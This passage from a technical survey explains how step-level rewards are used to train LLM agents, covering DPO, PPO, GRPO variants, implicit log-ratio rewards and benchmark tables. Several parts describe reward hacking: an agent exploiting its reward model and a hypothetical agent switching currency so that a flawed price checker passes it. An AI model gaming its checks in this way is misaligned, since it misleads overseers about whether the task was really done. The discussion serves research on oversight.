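Choudhury uses online DPO for this last stage, though PPO could also work. The agent writes alternative responses to a stored history, the reward model ranks them, and the DPO loss shifts probability towards the better one. A reward model can therefore supply labels for preference training as well as rewards for PPO. The agent doesn't have to execute the new responses, so this stage needs no environment.

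The table gives success rates on 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. In the last column, the agent samples 16 responses at every step and executes the one the reward model scores highest.

| Round | Agent alone, % | Best of 16 at each step, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT) | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 |

With the same prompt and no training, GPT-4o succeeded 65.7 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76.1 per cent. How much data the trained agent needed is unclear, because the description of the experiment gives 10,000 trajectories per round, but a later comparison gives 70,000 for the same scores.

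The reward model was also easy to exploit. In one run with a reward model trained on 10,000 trajectories, the agent's success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent after 400 training steps, while the reward it received on held-out tasks kept rising. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree about the exploited actions, but all their scores rose together, so only testing the agent on real tasks revealed the problem.

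Changing what the agent tried in the first round helped a great deal, even with the same reward model, because a reward model cannot help the agent find a good action that the agent never proposes. Taking half of the histories from an expert raised the peak success rate from 73.9 to 82 per cent. Adding an instruction to explore different strategies raised it to 84 per cent. Choudhury removed this instruction from the prompt during training.

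### Promise and progress

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) train their reward model to predict promise and progress. Promise is the expected final reward after an action, like the step scores above. Progress is the change in promise since the previous action. If the agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time after its first search and 80 per cent after then applying the filter, the second action has a promise of 0.8 and a progress of +0.4. When each action has only one possible result and the only reward comes at the end, progress equals the advantage.

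The training loss adds the squared errors in promise and in progress. A model that predicted promise perfectly would also predict progress perfectly, so the progress term matters only because predictions are imperfect. This term penalises errors that distort the difference in promise between two consecutive steps, but not errors that affect both steps equally. When Xi and colleagues removed it, performance fell on their agent tasks.

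They also avoid running extra rollouts from each step by using temporal-difference learning, which combines the trajectory's final reward with the reward model's own predictions at later steps to produce the labels. Labels from rollouts required 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks in a grid world. A search guided by the reward model still did better with the temporal-difference labels, scoring 76.0 against 70.5 on WebShop and 89.8 against 88.3 on BabyAI.

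But this was a weak version of rollout labelling, because it gave a step the full score of 1 if any of 16 rollouts succeeded. A step that leads to success in only 10 per cent of rollouts would get that score 81 per cent of the time. Averaging the rollouts, as IPR does, would keep much more of the information about how often a step leads to success.

Most of these experiments used the reward model to choose among actions or trajectories. Xi and colleagues also used it to train a 3-billion-parameter agent with PPO on BabyAI and on TextCraft, a crafting game. The agent improved more steadily with this reward model than with their other reward models. They did not compare this approach with training on preference pairs.

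### Step advantages without a reward model

Many recent methods calculate step advantages directly from outcomes. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which looks for environment states that recur across several attempts at a task and compares the actions taken there. In the notation of *State2State* (2026), each action's advantage is

A = A_episode + ω A_step

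where A_episode compares whole attempts, as in GRPO, A_step compares actions from the same state, and ω weights the second term. If four attempts reach the same page of lamps and two of them apply the filter, GiGPO can compare the filter with the other choices without any extra rollouts. If no state recurs, A_step is zero and only the GRPO term remains.

*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* notes that matching states loosely finds more comparisons but groups together actions with different histories, while matching them strictly leaves many steps with nothing to compare. *AdaStep* (2026) adjusts the weight of the step term at each state according to how much the choice of action explains the variation in results. It still needs matching states, which continuous or partly hidden environments may not provide.

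In *CAPO*, first called StepPO, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for matches by training a critic to predict the value of the history before each action. Standard PPO calculates advantages token by token, although the environment changes only after a complete action. CAPO calculates one advantage per action and clips whole actions instead of tokens.

Discounting shrinks later rewards much more when it is applied at every token than at every action. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 100 tokens later counts for 0.6 per cent of its value under token-level discounting, while a reward four actions later counts for 81 per cent under action-level discounting. With this factor, CAPO scored 63.0 on WebShop using token-level advantages and 73.5 using action-level ones. Without discounting, the gap was only about a point.

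The table compares success rates from training with identical data and prompts, averaged over three runs:

| Method | ALFWorld unfamiliar, 1.7B model | WebShop, 1.7B model | ALFWorld unfamiliar, 4B model | WebShop, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 69.4 | 34.6 | 72.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO | 75.4 | 36.2 | 74.6 | 44.2 |
| GiGPO | 69.4 | 41.8 | 79.1 | 50.0 |
| CAPO | 79.9 | 45.6 | 86.6 | 58.2 |

CAPO performed best throughout, while GiGPO did worse than GRPO on ALFWorld with the smaller model. But CAPO's credit assignment is less precise than "action-level" suggests. In these experiments, Wang and colleagues used a setting in which the critic's later predictions cancel, so an action's advantage is roughly the final reward minus the value of the history before it. If that value is 0.4 and the agent applies the filter but later fails, applying the filter gets an advantage of −0.4. Successful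 runs offset this on average, but a single failed run still penalises its good steps.

### How Tree-GRPO resembles step-level DPO

Tree-GRPO, the method in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starts several attempts at a task, picks random steps in them, and has the agent branch off from those steps with new continuations. Each attempt and its branches form a tree, and comparing branches within a tree gives an update that closely resembles DPO's.

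The argument assumes that every continuation from a branching point either wins, with a reward of 1, or loses, with a reward of 0. If the agent wins with probability p, the average reward is p, so a win has an advantage of 1 − p and a loss has an advantage of −p. Reinforcement learning weights the gradient of each outcome's log probability by its frequency times its advantage:

p(1 − p) ∇log p_win − (1 − p)p ∇log p_loss = p(1 − p) [∇log p_win − ∇log p_loss]

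The bracket has the same form as the one in the DPO gradient. Only the weight in front differs. The proof uses a version of step-level DPO without a reference policy, and at β = 1 the weight in that version is 1 − p:

| Probability of winning | Weight in Tree-GRPO | Weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DPO and Tree-GRPO train at nearly the same strength when the agent usually wins, but differ a hundredfold when it almost never does. This is because the DPO formula applies to pairs that already contain a winner and a loser, and an agent that wins 1 per cent of the time produces one of each in only about 2 per cent of its pairs of attempts. Once a dataset contains a rare success, DPO can train on it at nearly full strength, while Tree-GRPO needs the agent to succeed again. DPO loses this advantage if all its pairs come from new attempts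 by the agent.

The proof of equivalence assumes that every attempt either wins or loses, but a WebShop purchase can earn 0.5. It also treats all winning continuations as a single outcome, although DPO trains on one particular text at a time. The actual algorithm divides advantages by their standard deviation, which would change the weight to the square root of p(1 − p). It also adds a second advantage, which the proof doesn't cover, that compares attempts across trees because the average over a few branches is unreliable. The experiments compared Tree-GRPO with other reinforcement learning methods and with prompting, but not with step-level DPO, so they do not show which weight trains a better agent.

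### When the two routes share an optimum

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and the reward-model route produce the same policy from the same pairs if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that a policy's log ratios can express, training reaches the optimum at every stage, and the network can represent the best policy. This holds however few pairs there are and whatever actions they cover. Neither the reward model nor the new samples it scores can add information to the labels it learned from.

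This last argument is weaker for agents, because when an agent completes new tasks in the environment, the outcomes are new information. Agents also benefit from interaction by learning to recover from mistakes, since a shopping agent, for example, can go back to the previous page. Swamy and colleagues doubt that language models get this benefit, because a model normally can't take back text it has written.

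DPO and optimisation against a reward model can produce different policies when the network cannot represent the ideal policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example with three actions, DPO made the policy worse. Exact optimisation against the true reward could not make it worse, although optimisation against a poor reward model could.

Actions that no preference pair covers are a more disputed case. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy obtainable by optimising against a reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. In their example, the reference policy takes each of two actions half the time and never takes a third. In the only preference pair, the first action is preferred to the second. A policy that takes the third action 90 per cent of the time and the first 10 per cent minimises the DPO loss, because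 it gives the second action zero probability. The KL penalty in PPO rules out this policy, because the reference policy never takes the third action.

The proof holds only if that probability is exactly zero, which a language model does not normally assign. If the probability is positive, however small, a reward model can lead to the same mistake as DPO. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.2 for the filter, 0.4 for the purchase and 0.4 for the next page, with β = 0.5. A reward model learns from comparisons that the filter is worth 1 more than the purchase, but the comparisons don't include the next page. If the model gives the next page the same reward as the purchase, the optimal policy turns the page 18 per cent of the time. If it gives the next page 0.9 more than the purchase, the optimal policy does so 56 per cent of the time. Both reward models fit the comparisons equally well,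 and both policies have the same DPO loss.

So the data don't determine the choice with either method, and the outcome depends on how the trained network generalises. In a small simulation by Xu, Fu and colleagues, with eight prompts and eight possible responses, both DPO and a reward model overrated some responses outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such responses low because its KL penalty applies to everything the policy samples. An agent developer can also run new rollouts from the actions the agent has started to favour, which corrects the reward model on those actions.

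### Whether judging is easier than acting

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and found that optimising against a reward model worked better in practice than learning directly from preference pairs, even with the same starting model, preference data and loss. One model learned from the human-labelled pairs with ordinary DPO. For another, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and used DPO to prefer the highest-scoring summary to the lowest-scoring one. With the same number of training steps, the second model won more comparisons judged by GPT-4o. The second method also improved a model that had already finished ordinary DPO, with no new human labels.

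They attribute this to a gap between generating and verifying. A model can learn what counts as success in a maze by seeing only that routes that reach the exit without crossing walls beat all others, but to learn a policy directly, it needs to know the best direction at every junction. If training favours simple functions, it will find the simple reward first, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that suit a simple reward.

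Several results support this for summaries. The reward model predicted held-out preferences better than a policy trained on the same data, with the policy's log probabilities used as rewards. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary almost as well. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for the new samples barely helped, so the extra training data alone does not explain the gain.

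The explanation applies less clearly to steps. It is easy to check whether a purchased lamp costs less than $40, but harder to predict whether opening the advanced search form will lead to success, because that depends on what this particular agent does next. Liu and colleagues, surveying work on reasoning, likewise find that step reward models often help to select answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less certain. Rewards for final outcomes sometimes work better there, and the model being trained can exploit noisy step rewards.

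### What the experiments hold fixed

A fair comparison of PPO with training on stored pairs would keep the task and the starting model the same and change only the training method. In practice, training on stored pairs often uses older data than PPO, may take its labels from a different source, and may compare whole trajectories while PPO adjusts single tokens. The table shows which of these differences were present in the main comparisons.

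| Comparison | Result | Loss | Freshness of data | Source of labels | Size of unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: ETO and PPO, three agent benchmarks | ETO ahead | Differs | Differs | Both use outcomes; ETO adds expert trajectories | Differs |
| Xiong and colleagues: IPR and Step-PPO, three agent benchmarks | IPR ahead by 4.6 points on average | Differs; IPR adds imitation | Differs | Both use step scores; IPR adds outcomes | Differs |
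| Rafailov and colleagues: DPO and PPO, film reviews | DPO ahead at equal divergence | Differs | Differs | Same classifier; DPO sees only the order | Whole text; tokens within PPO |
| Xu, Fu and colleagues: DPO and PPO, dialogue | PPO ahead | Differs | Differs | Original pairs; reward model for PPO | Whole text; tokens within PPO |
| Swamy and colleagues: offline and online DPO, summaries | Online ahead | Same | Differs | People; reward model fitted to their labels | Same |

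Both agent comparisons favour preference pairs, but neither isolates the effect of using them instead of optimising against a reward model. Their PPO results may also be unusually poor, since training on outcomes with PPO made the agent collapse on ALFWorld. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised completion rates on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 3 to 7 per cent to between 67 and 76 per cent. The base models and rewards were different, so this does not reverse the earlier comparison, but it shows that PPO does not always collapse on agent tasks. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO for language models depends heavily on normalising advantages, using large batches and updating the reference model gradually.

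A second experiment by Swamy and colleagues better separates the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the label source. They sampled all the summaries from the fine-tuned model and had GPT-4o label them. DPO on these labels did about as well as DPO on a reward model's labels for new samples from the same fine-tuned model. A further round of sampling, this time from the DPO-trained model, improved performance. The reward model was therefore most useful for labelling the improved policy's samples.

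For agents, the nearest equivalent is Xiong and colleagues' test of predicted step scores, which kept the loss and the unit the same. Replacing rollouts with a reward model lowered the WebShop score by 2.4 points. They did not test whether using the reward model to label new actions throughout training could have made up the difference.

### Costs and extra uses

Offline DPO takes the fewest resources to update an agent, because it reuses stored pairs and needs no new interaction with the environment. Choudhury's method also needs no new interaction during updates, but it requires training and running a reward model. PPO and GRPO need new attempts in the environment throughout training.

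The slowest part of that training depends on the environment. On WebShop, a fast simulation, Wang and colleagues measured 190 seconds per CAPO iteration on eight H100 GPUs. Updating the critic took 101 seconds and running the agent only 14. GRPO has no critic to update, but in their experiments it needed eight attempts per task. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that on practical agent tasks the attempts take up most of the training time, and that calls to a commercial search engine are an added expense. Chen, Liu and colleagues note in *STEP* that GRPO makes as many attempts at easy tasks as at hard ones.

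Step rewards require extra computation. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) points out that tree methods must finish trajectories that have already gone wrong, while judges require a model call at every step. It proposes predicting whether a step is correct from the agent's internal activations, which takes almost no extra computation. But when earlier steps contained errors, simple predictors based on the network's hidden states tended to rank steps that continued the error above steps that repaired it. Training on those rewards would teach the agent not to recover. *PAIR* corrects for this with a second predictor based on the model's attention.

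Reward models are also hard to build for some agents. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may send an email or delete a file, which rules out repeated rollouts from the same point. They also note that reward models trained for one task often fail on another.

If developers can build a reward model, they can also use it to choose among actions while the agent is working, which stored preference pairs don't allow. In Choudhury's first round, this raised the success rate from 73.9 to 84.3 per cent. The method executes only the chosen action, so it would also suit a live website. The search that Xi and colleagues use runs several trajectories at once, so it needs several copies of the environment.

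A reward model can also learn from a history that occurs only once, because each scored action is its own training example. Choudhury tried training the reward model on pairs of actions instead, which meant discarding every history with only one recorded action. Agents trained with either reward model did about equally well, even though the pairwise model had far less data. This suggests that comparisons are an efficient form of training data when available.

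The reward model's scores also show how much better one action is than another. PPO and GRPO can use this difference to penalise a disastrous action more than a slightly inferior one. Choudhury's agent loses this benefit because online DPO reduces the scores to a ranking again.

### What recent agents use

Oh and colleagues call reinforcement learning the dominant way to train language models, including agents, after pretraining, and Kim, In and colleagues report that GRPO has recently replaced PPO. Most systems trained this way, however, do not use a learned step reward model. According to *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they mostly reward the finished trajectory, using fixed rules or a model's score. The newer methods assign credit to individual steps using repeated states, branches or a critic. Some agents that operate computers, including UI-TARS and EvoCUA, are still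 trained on preference pairs.

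## Reading step rewards from the log ratio

The two routes from feedback to a policy overlap, because a model trained on preferences can also serve as a reward model. A developer can keep the trained model and its reference policy, and score any action with the estimate of reward from the DPO derivation:

r(s, a) = β log(π_θ(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Researchers call such a scorer an implicit reward model, or an implicit process reward model if it scores steps. Its scores can help train another model or choose among another model's actions as it runs.

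### Why the log ratio can score a step

In the lamp example with β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the filter's probability from 0.20 to 0.649 and cuts the purchase's from 0.40 to 0.176. The formula gives the filter a score of +0.59 and the purchase a score of −0.41. These differ by exactly 1, the true difference in reward. Each score is the action's reward minus 0.41, which is the highest expected reward the agent can achieve from this history after the KL penalty is subtracted.

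Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that training on whole answers is enough to obtain step scores. Let R be the log-ratio reward of a complete answer, and let q_t be the sum of the scores of its first t steps. Then

q_t = β log E[exp(R/β)]

where the average E runs over every way in which the reference policy might finish the answer from there. The proof is short. In the average, the reference probability of each possible ending cancels against the denominator of its ratio. This leaves the trained model's probabilities for all possible endings, which add up to one. The cancellation also works for an agent, if the average includes the environment's possible responses. The running total is thus an average of the final rewards still within reach, and a step's score is the change that the step makes to it.

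The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it can't show that the scores are correct. R is the reward the model has learned, and it has to be right for endings that may not appear in the training data.

The average also gives more weight to the best endings. Suppose one in five endings after a step earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The ordinary average is 0.2. Apart from a constant shared by the whole task, the formula gives 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. With rewards on this scale, a step that occasionally works scores almost as highly as one that always does when β is low.

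To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and trained a copy of it with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The trained copy then chose one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions written by each of three models, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Its choices were right 50.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 47.8 per cent for a process reward model trained on rollout labels. A single solution from each model would have been right 39.1 per cent of the time on average. However, ranking solutions by their log probability under the original Llama model, with no further training, gave 45.8 per cent.

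The saving in computation is clearer. A variant trained with a cross-entropy loss on individual solutions scored 48.4, and its data collection and training together took about 1/39 of the computation the rollout method needed.

### When the reading fails

Labels on whole answers, like labels on whole trajectories, fix only the sum of the step rewards, so a model can rank answers well and still credit the wrong steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 0.6-billion-parameter reward models. A DPO-trained model averaged 26.3 per cent at picking the best of several solutions, and an explicit reward model averaged 27.1. The DPO-trained model scored only 27.8 out of 100 at locating the wrong step in a solution, against 38.2 for the explicit one. With 8-billion-parameter models, the scores on this second test were closer, at 42.4 and 45.3. The solutions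 in that test also had a different format from the training data, which may have hurt the DPO-trained model more.

Very rare text can also produce misleading scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) points out that the log ratio can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. If training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the log ratio is 4.6, about four times that of the price filter in the lamp example. The paper therefore multiplies each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the filter a score of 0.50 and the junk token 0.0002. The problem is less serious when the scorer is given only actions that an agent has proposed.

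A good scorer can be a poor problem-solver. Before training, Yuan and colleagues' Llama model solved 45.2 per cent of the test problems. DPO made it their best scorer but reduced this to 25.8 per cent. KTO produced their worst scorer, which solved 46.6 per cent. Likelihood displacement would explain this, because it can preserve a model's ranking of answers while worsening the answers it writes. This result is a good reason to train the scorer and the agent as separate models.

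### A critic that sees the reference solution

SWEET-RL, which Zhou and colleagues tested on ColBench, uses two models in this way. In ColBench's programming task, the agent gets a function's signature and a rough description, and must ask a simulated colleague for the missing details. Ten hidden unit tests then check whether the function is correct. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agent supplied 15,000 trajectories for training.

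The scorer, or critic, starts as a copy of the same model. It reads the conversation and also the reference solution, c, which the agent never sees. Its score for a reply of L tokens is the average log ratio per token:

A(s, a) = (1/L) Σ_l log(π_θ(token l | s, c) / π_ref(token l | s, c))

Zhou et al. paired trajectories from the same task, marked the one with the higher final reward as preferred, and trained the critic to give it the higher total score. At each turn of the stored conversations, they then sampled 16 candidate replies from the agent and ranked them with the critic. They drew a preferred reply at random from the top half and a dispreferred one from the bottom half, and trained the agent on these pairs with ordinary DPO. This stage needs no further conversation with the agent's colleague.

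| Training | Success on backend programming, % |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4 |
| Imitation of successful trajectories | 28.2 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 34.4 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2 |
| SWEET-RL, critic with a regression head | 36.2 |
| SWEET-RL, no division by length | 3.6 |

SWEET-RL succeeded on about 60 more of the 1,000 test tasks than DPO, too many for luck in the choice of tasks to explain. With SWEET-RL, the small agent matched GPT-4o's success rate of 40.4 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter agent trained on the same conversations, which the smaller model had generated, reached 45.6 per cent with SWEET-RL and 41.8 per cent with DPO.

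The reference solution accounts for the largest useful part of the gain. A critic that can see the finished function can identify which question would uncover a missing condition. Without the reference solution, SWEET-RL did slightly worse than DPO on whole trajectories, so splitting the outcome into step scores did not help by itself. A critic that sees the solution might also reward a lucky guess at the hidden details. Zhou and colleagues prove that this extra information doesn't bias the policy gradient on average, but the proof covers standard reinforcement learning, and they trained the agent with DPO.

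Reward models usually use a regression head, a new output layer that produces a number. Replacing the log ratio with this head lowered performance by 4.2 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer generalisation, since the log ratio reuses the output that the language model learned in pretraining.

Without the division by length, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter until training collapsed. This is probably because text sampled from the reference policy has a negative log ratio on average. The total therefore tends to fall as a reply gets longer, so ranking by totals favours short replies. Dividing by length removes this bias, but the theory requires the scores to add up to the log ratio of the trajectory, and after the division they no longer do.

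The critic also needs enough data. With 3,000 training samples, SWEET-RL did worse than DPO on whole trajectories, and it outperformed DPO only with more data. On ColBench's web-design task, its pages beat GPT-4o's 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent for DPO. However, the critic for that task used a regression head, so the result is not evidence about the log ratio.

### Step rewards inside reinforcement learning

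SWEET-RL trains its critic once, on stored conversations. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, instead update the scorer throughout training. Their method, iStar, repeats this cycle:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the outcomes sort the attempts into preferred and dispreferred trajectories.
2. A step reward model learns from these pairs with a DPO loss over whole trajectories. Its reference policy is the latest snapshot of the agent.
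3. Each action receives β times its log ratio as a step reward, where the ratio compares the step reward model with that snapshot.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the agent with the advantage A = A_episode + α A_step.

A_episode compares the outcomes of the eight attempts, as in GRPO. A_step standardises the step rewards across all the actions in those attempts. This puts actions from different histories on one scale, which would be a mistake with raw chances of success. Log ratios are better suited to this because each already has the value of its history subtracted. Standardising also cancels β, so β matters only while the step reward model is being trained.

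Liu, Wang and colleagues mostly combined iStar with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others. Over three runs, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 86.5 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.4 for RLOO alone and 84.1 for GiGPO. GiGPO's results varied by about four points between runs, so iStar's lead over it is uncertain. The lead was clearer on VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent sees a picture of a room and pushes boxes onto targets. iStar solved 91.7 per cent of these puzzles, RLOO 86.3 and GiGPO 85.9.

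In SOTOPIA's hardest conversations, iStar raised the goal score of a Llama 3.1 agent from 6.68 to 7.16 with GPT-4o as the partner, and from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself. These are improvements of 0.48 and 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, or about 7 and 2 per cent, though the paper reports them as 48 and 14 per cent.

A set of single runs compared different step signals:

| Step signal added to RLOO | WebShop success, % | VisualSokoban success, % |
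|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| The puzzle's own step rewards | not available | 87.5 |
| Log ratio for each token | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Log ratio for each step, added to the outcome reward | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| Log ratio for each step, as a separate advantage (iStar) | 89.1 | 93.0 |

The same scorer helped much more when it rated whole actions than single tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in token scores over long trajectories. These gaps may be somewhat overstated, because the iStar run on WebShop in this comparison scored 2.6 points above iStar's three-run average.

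The puzzle's built-in rewards give 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and subtract 1 for pushing it off and 0.1 for every step. They improved the agent less than the learned scores did. A box on a target can still block the way to another target, so these immediate rewards are a poor measure of progress. But the VisualSokoban scorer was a text-only model, while the agent was a related model that also takes images as input. The scorer's log ratios therefore include differences that existed before any training, which makes WebShop the cleaner test of the theory.

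### Choosing actions at run time

A log-ratio scorer can also improve an agent without changing its weights. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, ran Monte Carlo tree search with a small agent, Phi-3-mini, and took the best trajectory in each tree. For each step in that trajectory, they paired its action with the lowest-valued alternative. They trained a separate 1.3-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO. In use, the agent proposes five actions at each step and executes the one with the highest log ratio. Like Choudhury's selection among 16 responses, this never requires undoing an action.

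On 100 WebShop tasks, the scorer raised Phi-3-mini's average reward from 0.30 to 0.61. Training the agent itself with ETO gave 0.53. Letting it make five complete attempts and keeping the best gave 0.50, even though that method used the true outcome to choose. The same scorer also helped agents that had supplied none of its data, raising GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.64 and GPT-4-turbo from 0.58 to 0.64. Reusing a scorer this way is useful for commercial models, whose weights most developers cannot train.

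The scorer ordered held-out pairs correctly 83 per cent of the time on WebShop and 67 per cent on HotPotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on HotPotQA to its all-or-nothing reward, which they say makes fine distinctions between actions harder to learn. The average reward on HotPotQA still rose from 0.20 to 0.35.

### Reading a model that is already trained

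Oh and colleagues score steps without training a scorer. They use the log ratio between a released model trained with reinforcement learning and an earlier checkpoint of the same model. They call this ratio the progress advantage.

The name reflects a point about chance. In an unpredictable environment, luck keeps a trajectory's log ratios from adding up to its reward. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, however, each action still satisfies

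β log(π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Q* is the value of taking the action, averaged over everything the environment might return, and V* is the value of the history. A search therefore gets the same score whether or not it happens to turn up a sale, which is what a developer wants when judging the action. The coefficient β is usually unknown for a released model, but it only rescales the scores and doesn't affect their order.

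Oh and colleagues used the scores to pick one of eight attempts at each task. The table compares this with greedy decoding, in which the model makes one attempt and always chooses the most probable next token.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 4B, greedy, % | Gemma 4 4B, best log ratio, % | Qwen3.5 9B, greedy, % | Qwen3.5 9B, best log ratio, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, calling tools over several turns | 19.0 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
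| WebShop | 32.0 | 45.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| AgentDojo, office tasks with tools | 48.5 | 43.3 | 94.8 | 91.8 |
| τ²-bench, airline customer service | 34.0 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 |

On average, this beat three trained reward models and several measures of the model's own confidence. But on BFCL and AgentDojo, using a scorer to choose among eight attempts did no better than making one greedy attempt.

The scores also predicted whether a trajectory would succeed. The measure is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On the airline tasks, four models achieved between 0.72 and 0.87, mostly better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. On the retail tasks of the same benchmark, three of the four reached only 0.68 to 0.72, while the judge reached 0.85 to 0.90. A third test used the lowest-scoring step to guess where a team of agents had gone wrong.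 On hand-built agent teams, this was nearly as accurate as a model trained for the task.

Token scores can be turned into one number by taking averages, minimums or maximums, and Oh and colleagues picked the best combination for each task. Picking this way makes the results look better than they should, though Oh and colleagues report that one fixed rule still beat the baselines.

The paper's most informative experiment used a model whose true reference policy was known. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle and used the log ratio to choose among 128 attempts. On Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, the log ratio with the true reference found a successful attempt for every puzzle. With the older base model as the reference, the choice was only 4.1 points better than random, because the base model differs from the trained one in many ways unrelated to the puzzle,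 and these differences obscure the signal. On FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80 per cent of the time, even the true reference left a large gap to the best possible choice, because the log ratio does not account for luck.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about single-step rewards. It found that individual actions by an agent trained with reinforcement learning did not consistently beat the base model's. These actions were also quite plausible under the base model, with an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2, compared with 10.3 for the base model's own actions. If training mainly improves how actions fit together, the log ratio of a single action may be a poor measure of its quality, even when the total over a trajectory is informative.

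### Whether the gain comes from the labels or the loss

Zhai and colleagues ran the most direct test on an agent task by training a second scorer with the same DPO loss, but on pairs of whole trajectories. With five candidate actions per step, this scorer raised the WebShop reward from 0.30 to 0.50, while the scorer trained on step-level pairs reached 0.61. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore required no step labels. The step-level scorer's advantage was similar with three candidates (0.08) and seven (0.12). These proportions are rough because the test set had 100 tasks.

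In mathematics, a second round of training on step labels from rollouts did not improve Yuan and colleagues' DPO-trained scorer, whose average went from 50.4 to 50.1. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better.

Changing the loss can help even when the labels stay the same. Gao, Chen and colleagues applied each solution's outcome to every partial solution along the way, so that training constrained the running totals of the step rewards as well as their final sum. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 39.1 at locating errors, up from 27.8 with DPO. Its step scores were also more useful in reinforcement learning. GRPO with outcome rewards alone averaged 14.5 per cent on five sets of mathematics problems. Adding step scores from the DPO-trained model lowered the average to 14.0, while adding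 scores from the model trained with the new loss raised it to 16.3.

The agent experiments show where information about individual steps can come from when nobody labels them. In SWEET-RL, it came largely from the reference solution. iStar had no reference solution, but it collected new attempts throughout training, about 25,600 on WebShop, and its scorer could learn from the actions that recurred in successful attempts. Zhai and colleagues took their step-level pairs from branches of a search tree, which compare alternatives at the same point.

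No agent study has yet trained both a log-ratio scorer and a regression head on each kind of label, outcome and step. Zhou and colleagues varied the form of the scorer but used only outcome labels, and found that the log ratio added 4.2 points. Zhai and colleagues kept the log ratio and varied the labels, and step labels added 0.11. These gains come from different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the form of the scorer or the kind of label matters more.

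## What step feedback means for oversight

The source of a step label determines what an agent learns when the final check is flawed. Some labels come from later outcomes. Rollouts, search trees and log ratios trained on final results give a step a high score if trajectories containing it tend to end well. Other labels record whether an overseer, either a person or a model, approves of the step itself after reading the history and the proposed action. Both kinds produce preference pairs in the same format, but they can reward opposite behaviour.

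### A shortcut in the lamp task

Suppose the program that checks the lamp order only compares the number in the price field with 40 and ignores the currency. An agent that switches the shop's display to Kuwaiti dinars can then buy the $55 lamp for about 17 dinars and pass. Nearly every lamp on the page costs less than 40 dinars, so all five rollouts after the switch might earn 1, compared with an average of 0.8 after the price filter. A method that ranks actions by their rollouts will rank the switch above the filter, and more rollouts will only make that ranking more certain.

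A judge who reads the task sees an agent changing the currency for no good reason, and may give the action a low score. Even if the judge dismisses the switch as harmless, it earns no credit for helping the $55 purchase pass the check, because the judge scores that purchase separately.

Outcome labels can also encourage unnecessary tool calls, even without any trickery by the model. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tracked models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Their tool calls rose by 65 per cent during training, because an unnecessary call doesn't reduce the reward if the answer is right. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs that ranked correct answers with few calls above correct answers with many cut its tool use by 82.8 per cent and raised its accuracy by 3 per cent.

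### Optimising each step for approval

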